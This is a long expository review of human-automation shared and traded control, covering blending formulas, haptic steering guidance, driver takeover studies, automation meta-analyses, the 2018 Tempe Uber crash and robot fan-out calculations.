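| 0.8 | 40 cm/s (impossible) | 90 cm/s (impossible) | 4 cm/s right |

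When the operator and robot share control equally, the operator has to push the stick halfway just to stop the arm, and can reach the left canister only slowly. When the robot's share is 0.8, the arm goes to the wrong canister whatever the operator does with the stick.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending can leave a robot permanently stuck only if the software opposes every possible command and weights its own so that the two exactly cancel. This proof doesn't help the operator at a share of 0.8, whose arm is moving the wrong way. Making the share depend on the software's confidence helps more. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, people quickly moved against a robot heading for the wrong object, which lowered the software's confidence and returned control to them.

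Averaging can also fail when both commands are sensible. If the operator steers left around a pipe and the software steers right, averaging the commands sends the robot straight into the pipe. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, therefore argued for keeping many possible paths open and choosing one that is safe and close to what the operator wants. Bowman and Zhang, in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, objected to giving the robot the same share of control over every direction of movement, because it then has too much influence over some and too little over others. They set a separate share for each, so a robot could help a lot with turning the gripper and very little with moving it sideways.

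Another alternative is policy shaping, which *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) contrasts with blending. The software takes the person's command into account when it plans, and the robot executes only the software's command. This avoids averaging two incompatible paths, but the person doesn't control the movement directly and depends on the software to interpret their command correctly.

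### Two forces on one wheel

In haptic shared control, the person and the automation both apply force to the same wheel, stick or pedal, and its position still directly controls the machine. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a common version for cars in which a motor acts like a spring attached to the steering wheel:

guiding torque = K × (θₐ − θ)

The wheel is at angle θ, the automation's target angle is θₐ, and K is the stiffness of the spring. If K is 0.1 newton-metres per degree, a driver who wants to steer 10 degrees away from the target angle has to hold the wheel against a torque of 1 newton-metre. If K is 0.5, the torque is 5 newton-metres. Designers can keep the torque low enough that the driver can always override the automation.

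Drivers can feel this kind of disagreement in their hands, but with blending, the operator of the arm has to infer it from a movement that doesn't match the command. Abbink and colleagues similarly criticize an aircraft design that adds the autopilot's input to the pilot's, because the pilot feels the autopilot's actions as disturbances to resist and can't easily tell what the autopilot is doing to the aircraft.

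Stiffer steering guidance helps the driver more when the automation is right but is harder to overcome when it is wrong. Griffiths and Gillespie, whose work Abbink and colleagues review, found that guidance improved lane-following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29 per cent. But when they put obstacles in the middle of the automation's path, drivers hit more of them with guidance than without.

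Abbink's laboratory tried a different way of helping drivers avoid obstacles. If something appears ahead, the wheel becomes looser around the angle that would steer the car into it, and in an emergency the motor pushes the wheel away from that angle. The driver chooses whether to go left or right, and the guidance then helps with the turn. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner with the guidance than without it.

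### Guides and barriers for a tool

Ficuciello and colleagues divide virtual fixtures into those that guide a tool along a path or surface and those that keep it out of a region. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula covers the guiding type if P is the part of the person's own movement that follows the path:

executed movement = movement along the path + (1 − α) × movement away from it

If a surgeon's hand moves 3 millimetres along the planned cut and 1 millimetre to the side, a fixture with α set to 0.8 lets the instrument move the full 3 millimetres forward but only 0.2 millimetres to the side.

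A simple barrier pushes back in proportion to how far the tool has crossed it:

force = k × depth past the boundary

If the stiffness k is 2 newtons per millimetre, a tool 1.5 millimetres over the line meets 3 newtons of resistance. Outside the forbidden region, the system applies no force. This kind of help avoids the problem of the wrong canister because the software needs only the boundary of the forbidden region and doesn't have to infer what the surgeon is aiming for.

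This method depends on putting the boundary in the right place. In simpler systems, the surgeon marks the forbidden region. Researchers are developing software that finds the region automatically and adjusts it as tissue moves. Placing the boundary is easier for robots that cut bone, such as ACROBOT and RIO, than for those that work in soft tissue, where movement may leave a fixed barrier protecting the wrong place.

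### Taking turns

Traded control avoids conflict over steering by giving either the person or the automation full authority at any one time, but something must trigger each handover. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists several triggers. The person may press a button, or the phase of the task or the vehicle's location may change. A monitoring system may also return control to the driver when it classifies them as distracted, though this gives control to someone it has just assessed as unfit to drive. In an emergency, the automation may override the person, as automatic braking does just before a collision.

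A person and a robot need not have equal authority to take control back from each other. A driver can usually end lane-keeping by turning the wheel, but the lane-keeping software is not allowed to override a driver who is steering. Emergency braking briefly reverses this, because its designers judged that a driver with less than a second left to act is unlikely to do better.

People can also be wrong about whether they or the machine is in control. Human-factors researchers call the resulting mistake a mode error, an action that would be right in one of the machine's modes but is wrong in its current one. The operator in the waste cell makes one by letting go of the stick when they wrongly believe the computer is holding the canister. Mode errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and some change automatically. According to de Winter and colleagues, investigators have implicated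 such errors in aviation accidents and in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Drivers face the same difficulty when lane-keeping, emergency braking and traffic-light detection can each be on or off independently.

In their article, De Winter and Abbink debate whether shared or traded control is better for cars. Abbink argues that driver and car should share control for as long as the driver is responsible for catching failures, because continuous contact with the wheel keeps the driver involved. De Winter replies that the benefits are small. In one simulator study, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of a narrow lane without haptic guidance and 7.4 centimetres with it, but they also drove faster with it, at 113.3 instead of 105.7 kilometres an hour. De Winter adds that no software can always predict when a driver wants to change lanes, so some conflicts are inevitable.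 De Winter and Abbink conclude that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones, but note that very few experiments had compared the two directly.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

George, Suryana and colleagues published such a comparison, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, in May 2026. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, each wearing a virtual-reality headset, used a steering wheel to drive along a two-way country road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. Their speed was fixed at 50 kilometres an hour, so they could steer but not brake or accelerate.

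Each person drove once without automation, then four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, the driver took over by applying more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque to the wheel, about as much as a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim. The automation began to take back control once the driver had applied less than that for a second.

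In all eight automated drives, the car at some point steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle. The car would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was unfinished and that they had to intervene if it behaved unsafely.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference, in standard deviations |
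|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | 0.35 |
| Strongest torque the driver used | Lower | 0.57 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
| Conflict in torque, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the automation's path | No clear difference | – |

The difference in reaction times is large, but George and colleagues measured reaction time differently in the two modes. A reaction began when the driver gained authority over the wheel under traded control, but when the driver's torque opposed the automation's under shared control. A driver who is already holding the wheel may resist a sudden turn before consciously noticing it, through the stiffness and reflexes of the arms. That resistance is useful, but it doesn't show that the driver understood the danger sooner. The numbers of takeovers are also hard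 to compare, because every new conflict counted as a takeover under shared control. The difference in time before a collision was smaller, but it is better evidence for shared control because it was defined the same way in both modes.

After each drive, drivers rated statements about control, mutual understanding, cooperation, responsibility, safety and trust from 1 to 10. Most of the statements came from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for meaningful human control. Drivers tended to rate shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car and working together with it, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation. They felt about equally responsible in both modes.

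George and colleagues had also predicted 15 relationships between what drivers did and how they felt. They confirmed one: the more driver and automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. Another was significant in the opposite direction, with drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reporting a stronger sense of control.

### Feeling in control and being in control

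Complacency could explain this, since people who feel in control may pay less attention and react late. George and colleagues doubt it because shared control had both the faster reactions and the higher scores for control. But their analysis adjusted for the mode, so complacency could still explain the result within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control than a small, early one.

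The result could also be a fluke. With 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce an average of about three false positives in every four such experiments. The evidence for this result (p = 0.014) is also much weaker than for the one about conflict (p = 0.001). Even if felt control and reaction time are unrelated, a driver's sense of control would still be a poor measure of their ability to avoid the motorcycle.

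The score for how well drivers felt understood has a similar limitation. The car followed a recorded path and had no model of the driver's intentions, so drivers were rating how well the path and the forces suited them. A manufacturer could therefore raise the score by making the wheel gentler, without making the car more responsive to what drivers want.

In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) found another gap between what people reported and what was measured. Twenty-four people guided a robot arm along a curve while tapping a rhythm, with the robot's share of the command set between 0 and 0.8. Changing the share clearly affected the workload and trust they reported, but had no clear effect on their tapping or their pupils, two common measures of mental effort.

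Asking people is still worthwhile, because they notice problems that the measurements don't show. Some of George's drivers said they had trouble readjusting after abrupt takeovers. One felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel forced certain moves, and another did under traded control when their hands were idle. Designers can use these comments to decide what to change, but they have to stage a failure and measure the result to find out whether drivers can prevent a crash.

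George and colleagues present their findings as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation, and they list several limitations. The participants were mostly students and academics with little experience of automated cars, and people may take more risks in a simulator. The automation was deliberately simple, and it gave no warnings or requests to take over and could not adapt its path to the driver. More advanced versions of either mode might compare differently. The questionnaire had only one to three questions for each property, and the experiment covered only the driver.

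### Steering a learned policy

Blending has become newly useful for robots with learned policies, which often handle familiar scenes well but fail when someone moves an object. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined a person's joystick commands with those of such a policy, without retraining it. Whenever the person let go of the stick, the policy had full control. When the person used it, the robot did one of three things: it followed the person alone, averaged the two commands equally, or set the policy's share by how closely they agreed:

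α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

θ is the angle between the two commands. If they point in opposite directions, the policy's share is about 0.002, so the operator at the canister rack would easily win. At a right angle it is 0.5. But if the person's command is 60 degrees away from the policy's, the policy still gets 95 per cent. The formula lets people reverse a wrong movement more easily than adjust one that is partly right, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that partial disagreements need a better method.

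Fourteen people tried all three methods and direct teleoperation in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real arm. The tasks included stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal average | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Share based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
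| Person takes over completely | 65.5% | 77.4% |

With the real arm, every combination of person and policy did much better than either alone. In simulation, averaging the two equally was no better than teleoperation, probably because one task needed a long movement directly against the policy. The combination with the highest success rate on the real arm let the person take over completely. This is a form of traded control in which even a slight input from the person triggers the switch. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether it was reliably better than the other two combinations.

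They also worked with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. Combining his commands with the policy's made him about 15 per cent faster with the real arm and no less successful, yet he preferred direct teleoperation and found it less demanding with that arm. He had received no training with the combined methods and didn't know which one was active, so he may have disliked the unpredictability more than the help.

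### Who made the mistake?

If an arm under blended control knocks over a canister, the operator may not know whether their own command or the software's caused it. Some people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment followed the robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in control, because the robot was doing what they wanted anyway. If it had then made a mistake, they might sincerely have taken the blame. Other people may also be too ready to blame the operator. De Winter and colleagues cite a study in which respondents blamed the driver more than the manufacturer or legislators for a crash caused by a sudden automation failure.

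The usual reply is that the robot should show what it is about to do. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a short account of the same experiment, people who had seen the robot make a mistake said they no longer trusted the aggressive setting because they couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right. Highlighting the canister the software has picked would let the operator object before the arm moves. George and colleagues recommend using touch, sight or sound to show what the automation is about to do, and making clear who has authority. Their drivers found gentle forces on the wheel informative but strong ones intrusive, so touch may work best for small corrections and a display for larger changes of plan.

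Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, note that people change their behaviour in response to the assistance, and the software then uses that behaviour to predict what they want. From a log of U, P and α, an investigator can see how much each side contributed at every instant, and whether the operator was pushing against the robot when it hit the canister. But the investigator can't tell what the operator would have done without the assistance, because the operator was reacting to an arm that the software was already helping to move.

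## Can a supervisor take over when the automation fails?

An operator who shares the steering with software is already at the controls when the software fails. A supervisor has to notice the failure, work out what the machine was doing, and then manually do a job they may not have done for weeks. People sometimes manage this, especially when they have minutes to respond and colleagues to help. When the failure is rare, sudden and unannounced, they often don't manage it in time.

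Much of the difficulty comes from the out-of-the-loop problem, the awareness and skill that people lose when they only watch.

### Why watching is harder than doing

Vigilance fades quickly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steady jumps and report any occasional double jumps. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour. An operator who watches a robot arm move canisters all afternoon has much the same job.

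Supervising a machine is harder when it rarely fails. If the arm in the waste cell makes 200 lifts a day and fails once in 10,000, its operator sees about one failure every 50 working days. On the other 49 days, every check finds nothing wrong. Researchers call it complacency when an operator in this position starts checking less often than the risk warrants. In experiments, people often miss the first failure and catch later ones because they have learned to look, but the supervisor of a very reliable robot may only ever see one failure.

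Someone can also look at the screen without knowing what is going on. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator with good awareness sees the grip force drop, realises that the canister is slipping and expects it to hit the pipe below. People who steer the arm pick up most of this information as they work, since they can't place the gripper without looking at the canister. A supervisor has to gather it deliberately, and quickly after an alarm.

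Skill fades more slowly. Moving the arm takes practice, and so does knowing how it behaves when a canister is heavier than expected. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including situations nobody could specify in advance. People therefore get less practice but have to solve harder problems. She added that the first supervisors of an automated plant still have the skills they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors won't. The most successful automation may therefore need the most investment in training.

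### Failures in a simulated telerobot

In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested these ideas with a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear materials, much like the arm in the waste cell. People operated it at five levels of automation. The experimenters also made the automation fail, so that the operator had to carry on by hand.

In normal running, people performed better at the higher levels of automation. After a failure, they coped best if they had been working at the lower, intermediate levels, where they still did a substantial part of the task. The degree of automation had rank correlations of about 0.32 with normal performance, −0.41 with manual performance after a failure, −0.63 with situation awareness and −0.78 with workload. With more automation, the operators had less to do and a poorer idea of what was happening. Competing work can't explain this, because they had only one task.

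Results varied a good deal between studies. Endsley and Kiris suggested after one experiment that intermediate levels of automation are safest, but in Endsley and Kaber's later experiment with ten levels, published in 1999, situation awareness tended to rise with automation.

### Eighteen experiments and a lumberjack

The suspected trade-off is that more automation helps while it works but does more damage when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors had tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

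For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by results. They compared the two rankings using a measure called Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment with three systems gives three pairs to compare. If the more automated system does better in two pairs and worse in the third, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A τ of 1 means more automation always went with better results, and −1 means it always went with worse ones.

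| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |

The benefit in normal running is well supported, but the evidence of harm to manual performance and situation awareness is weaker. The meta-analysis used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the expected direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither result would have reached the usual 5 per cent threshold. The method also treated every non-significant difference as a tie, so the averages show the direction of an effect but not its size. A τ of −0.34 doesn't mean that people did 34 per cent worse.

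Most of the participants were students, and only three of the experiments used experts. The meta-analysis also found no threshold in the degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk, which counts against the advice to choose a middle level of automation.

### The step from advice to choice

The drawbacks seemed to increase sharply when automation went from only gathering and analysing information to also selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between degree of automation and normal performance rose to 0.68, while the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90.

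One explanation is that people remember things better when they have produced them than when they have only read them, as research on memory has found. If software measures the gap between the gripper and the canister but the operator chooses the grip, the operator has to notice how the canister leans and what is next to it. If the software also chooses the grip, the operator can approve it without noticing either. When the software then fails, an operator who only approved the grip has to find out things that one who chose it would already know.

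This account is plausible, but the −0.90 rests on few experiments. Only nine of the 18 measured the return to manual work, apparently including only two of the six that crossed the boundary. Both came from the Berlin laboratory of Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis. The boundary was also found by searching for patterns after the main analysis, so it needs to be tested in new experiments at other laboratories. Until then, it is a reasonable warning to designers who are about to make a system choose automatically instead of recommending.

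### Nuclear crews who did not fall

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied this question in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight licensed crews tested a pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system. Each crew worked once in a manual condition and once at each of three degrees of automation. Each time, a valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice it and close another valve to compensate.

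Crews with more automation had higher measured situation awareness, although the lumberjack account predicts that they would know less and cope worse when the automation failed. The expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues gave five reasons why this was not a proper test:

- The valve had failed, while the procedure system itself had not.
- The measure of awareness asked how important various plant readings were, so operators could score well from general knowledge without knowing whether a valve was open.
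- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, and the study gave their answers little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure normal performance, so it could test only part of the trade-off.

The first objection is partly right. Good procedure software should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the lumberjack effect doesn't clearly predict trouble there. But the stuck valve also kept the automation from moving to the next step, and the crew had to continue without it. Supervisors of robots often face this kind of failure, in which the software is sound but something in the world has changed. A jammed cask lid would stop the arm in the waste cell in the same way.

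The objection about awareness is stronger. Researchers often measure awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking people what the current values are. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews instead rated the readings after each scenario was over, when they might already have worked out what had happened. This avoids interrupting realistic work, but the surprising finding that awareness improved depends on a measure with little track record.

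In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. To address the question of sample size, they added two scenarios from the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). These results make a large effect in that control room unlikely but don't rule out a small one. The operators' complaints are a reason to keep looking.

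The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction that should be revised if it fails in a realistic control room. Some of its defenders take it to mean that more automation makes a bad outcome more likely, by an amount that depends on training, displays and competing work. One negative result is only weak evidence against this second version. But the second version is also of little use to a designer until someone shows how much the likelihood rises and under what conditions.

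Defenders also point to accidents. In 2019, Gawron listed 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and a later classification attributed 58 per cent of them to crews who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. These cases show that professionals do fall out of the loop, but they can't show that less automation would have been safer, because the list leaves out crashes of manually flown aircraft and flights on which automation prevented a crash.

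Other experiments with experts are scarce. In one, 20 experienced air traffic controllers did better with software that detected conflicts between aircraft, as long as it was reliable. When it was unreliable, they seemed to do better without it, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14).

A nuclear crew has several people, written procedures and often some minutes to act, while someone running a robot arm alone may have none of these. The laboratory results, especially those from the simulated telerobot, therefore deserve more weight for robots than for control rooms. They give designers enough reason to test for the problem, but not enough evidence to predict how bad it will be.

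### What counts as a failure?

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it. They used aviation accidents to show what the narrow definition misses.

In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty altimeter that showed it just below ground level. The automatic throttle used that reading and cut the engines to idle, as it was designed to do when a plane is about to touch down. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died.

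Laboratory failures are usually simpler. The automation stops or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason. The article drew fifteen commentaries, some sharply critical, but none defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic. In one commentary, Kanaan and Donmez found that only two of 164 studies of automated driving included systemic failures like the one at Amsterdam. This matters to both sides of the dispute because a supervisor who reacts well when a robot stops may not react at all when it keeps operating on a bad sensor reading.

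### How long drivers take

Takeover time is usually measured from a car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In the 129 studies that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled in 2019, it averaged about 2.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 75 metres in that time.

Some drivers take much longer than average to respond. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Their response times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26, and drivers who had been reading were slower. In 26 seconds at 100 km/h, a car travels more than 700 metres. Drivers would presumably respond faster in an emergency, but they can also grab the wheel before they understand what is ahead. The car can also request help only if its software has detected the problem.

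With partial automation (SAE L2), the car may give no warning when the automation fails, so the driver has to be watching already. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) compared partial automation with manual driving in a meta-analysis of 41 studies and 1,482 people. Nineteen of the studies were on real roads and 22 were in simulators. Drivers using the automation were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone. Their mental workload did not differ significantly from that of manual driving.

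These results suggest that drivers using partial automation give at least some of their attention to other things, when the hope was that automation would free them to look out for hazards. Drivers' behavior may also change over time in ways the averages don't show. In one of the simulator studies, drivers' reactions to a test signal slowed after 40 minutes of automated driving. In a four-week study of ten drivers on real roads, people handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the second part of the study.

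### Tesla drivers who felt safe

Since October 2020, some Tesla owners have used Full Self-Driving Beta, an L2 system for ordinary streets as well as motorways. According to *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla emailed drivers before they first used it, telling them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay extra attention and avoid complacency.

Interviews with 103 users suggest that this was not enough. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports that drivers became complacent over time with Tesla's standard system, Autopilot. Some took their hands off the wheel or stopped paying attention to the road, and some fell asleep. The car checked for hands by sensing torque on the steering wheel, and drivers defeated the check by hanging weights on it. The risk was high on simple motorways, where drivers had the least reason to watch the system.

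In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 99 of the interviews in terms of the tracking condition. They searched for remarks about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and noted whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

| What drivers felt | Car did what they wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 remarks | 13 remarks |
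| Unsafe | 0 remarks | 37 remarks |

Whenever drivers said they felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But this was also true in 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to correct it. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Another driver assumed that the car's choice was better than their own when it moved into a lane that didn't look faster, and the lane did turn out to be faster.

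Both drivers would give the same answer to a survey question about safety, yet only the first was clearly supervising the car. The second was learning to stop questioning it because it kept performing well. The interviewees were volunteers recruited through social media, so the numbers are a poor guide to how common each attitude is among Tesla drivers. The numbers also don't measure how often those drivers crash.

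### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. One employee was behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Car | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Sensors detect Herzberg; software keeps changing its classification of her and fails to predict her path | Looking down, away from the road |
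| 1.2 s | Software predicts a collision but delays braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 s | Car begins to slow and sounds an alert | |
| 0.02 s | | Takes the wheel |

The supervisor braked only after the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 4 metres from Herzberg when the alert came, too late for anyone to prevent the crash. To prevent it, the supervisor would have had to be watching the road already, and the Board concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to react. It named the supervisor's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause.

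The Board also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, which the company could have expected. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings of supervisors. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent needless braking. The supervisor was the only safeguard during that second, and the car gave no alert until the delay ended.

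Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In the ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use, the supervisor had the authority to brake and, if attentive, probably the ability. But Uber had made that ability depend on watching for long, uneventful periods, which people do badly, and had removed most of what might have supported it.

### Do the remedies work?

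Many researchers recommend transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes this as the main job of human-factors specialists. The paper includes cases in which automation performs as designed and an accident still follows.

The Amsterdam crash shows how hard that job is. The cockpit display showed the throttle's mode, but the crew didn't realize that the throttle was no longer maintaining their speed. A display for the waste cell should therefore show more than the current mode. It could show that the grip force is falling and that the arm will drop the canister in about four seconds.

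Reviews have found that transparency can improve awareness and help people recover from failures. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it included too few studies to be conclusive. Transparency doesn't help people who aren't looking, so it would have done little in Tempe without an earlier alert.

Keeping people active deals with that problem more directly. If the boundary in the meta-analysis is real, the most useful activity is choosing what the machine does next. The drawback is that, in the same experiments, people and machines usually performed better in normal running when the machine did more. The activity must also require attention to whatever might fail. Operators have to look at a canister to choose where to grip it, but they can press a button every five minutes to prove they are awake without looking at it. Tesla's torque sensor had the same weakness,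 since it detected force on the wheel, not whether the driver was watching the road. Shared steering keeps drivers physically involved, though the benefits in experiments so far have been modest.

Regularly running the real task by hand helps operators keep their skills. Trainers can also let people experience automation failures before they start work. Earlier research found that such training affects how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included it. The drop in performance after a failure might therefore be smaller for well-trained operators, which could partly explain why it did not show up among the nuclear crews.

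Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the operator and the machine as conditions change, for example by giving tasks back to an operator who has had little to do. This could keep operators involved without tiring them when they are busy. But each handover is another chance for the operator to be wrong about whether they or the machine is in control.

A convincing test of any of these remedies would use an unannounced failure, late in a quiet shift, with an operator who has not seen one for weeks. Such tests are expensive because each person can be fully surprised only once. Staging six failures in an hour yields more data per participant, but by the second failure the participant expects another.

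## How many robots can one person supervise?

Someone who supervises one reliable robot has too little to do, and their attention fades. With fifty robots, several are more likely to be waiting for help at once. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle at the same time, and engineers estimate it with a short formula. The result is an upper limit, and a safe number can be much lower, as the robotaxi company Waymo found during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

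### From neglect time to fan-out

A robot generally gets less done the longer its operator ignores it, because it drifts off course, meets an obstacle or finishes its job and waits. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect time as how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance.

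Let N be the neglect time and I the interaction time. In each cycle of N + I minutes, the robot takes up I minutes of the operator's time:

share of attention = I / (I + N)

The operator has no time left when the shares of all the robots add up to 1. The number of robots is then:

fan-out = (I + N) / I = 1 + N/I

Suppose a technician supervises inspection robots in several pumping stations, and each robot runs for 20 minutes before it needs one minute of help. Each robot takes up 1/21 of the technician's time, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is 21. In direct teleoperation, the time a robot can run without help is close to zero, so the fan-out is about one.

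A designer can raise the fan-out by lengthening N or shortening I, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A robot that drives half as fast takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time doubles even though it does no more work. A robot that accepts very detailed instructions may run alone for hours, but the operator may take so long to write them that the fan-out falls.

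### When requests arrive together

The technician can handle 21 robots only if each one needs help just as the technician finishes with the one before. If a fault stops all 21 at once, the first gets help immediately and the last waits 20 minutes. The average wait is 10 minutes.

Requests also bunch up by chance. The table uses a standard queueing model in which running times and help times follow exponential distributions with averages of 20 minutes and one minute.

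| Robots | Share of the technician's time in use | Average wait for help | Longest wait if all call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 39 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 15 | 67% | 1 minute 23 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 21 | 87% | 3 minutes 11 seconds | 20 minutes |

With 21 robots, the technician is free for 13 per cent of the shift, but can't use that time to help robots that stop later. Cutting the team to 10 reduces the average wait by about 80 per cent, but helps much less in the worst case, where the last robot still waits nine minutes. How much a wait matters depends on where the robot has stopped. An inspection robot can safely stand in an empty passage for 20 minutes, but not in front of a fire door.

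Later researchers added waiting time, W, to the formula:

fan-out = 1 + N / (I + W)

If each request involves a minute of waiting, the technician's limit falls from 21 robots to 11. In 2008, Mary Cummings (whose missile experiment Sharkey cited) and a co-author applied this approach to simulated drones. Their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67 per cent when they included waiting. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, which left drones waiting because the operator didn't realise they needed attention.

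### What a minute of help contains

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts. The operator has to check the robots and choose which one to help, recall what that robot was doing and understand its problem, work out a solution, and enter the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part, so a designer who times only that part will badly overestimate the fan-out. If the technician needs an extra 30 seconds to make sense of each scene, the limit drops from 21 robots to 14.

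The first two parts also grow with the team. More robots take longer to check, and the more their situations differ, the longer it takes to switch between them. I therefore rises as the team grows, although it is a constant in the simple formula.

Estimates of N can also be too high. Olsen and Wood first measured it by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. In practice, people left robots alone for much less time than this. They redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with harder ones.

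Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long each robot stayed active after a command, whether or not anyone was watching it. They then tested the formula on simulated robots that had the same controls but differed in ability. If the formula were complete, the calculated effort per request would be the same for every type of robot. The formula described much of the results, but they departed from it in ways that reflected the extra work of monitoring and switching.

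In one experiment that Olsen and Goodrich describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. They completed many more sums and drove slightly better with a more autonomous form of teleoperation, though there were very few participants. In 2009, Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots, steering the robots and looking for victims through their cameras. Teams did better with eight robots than with four or 12, and workload rose with every increase in the number of robots. Extra robots can therefore make a team perform worse, whereas the formula predicts that, at worst, they will stand idle.

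These limits apply to people who direct robots through a whole search, and a person who only answers occasional questions can supervise more robots. But the usual models ignore how robots affect one another. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, assumed that the robots' tasks were independent, although on a street one stopped robot can block the next.

### Advising a car or driving it

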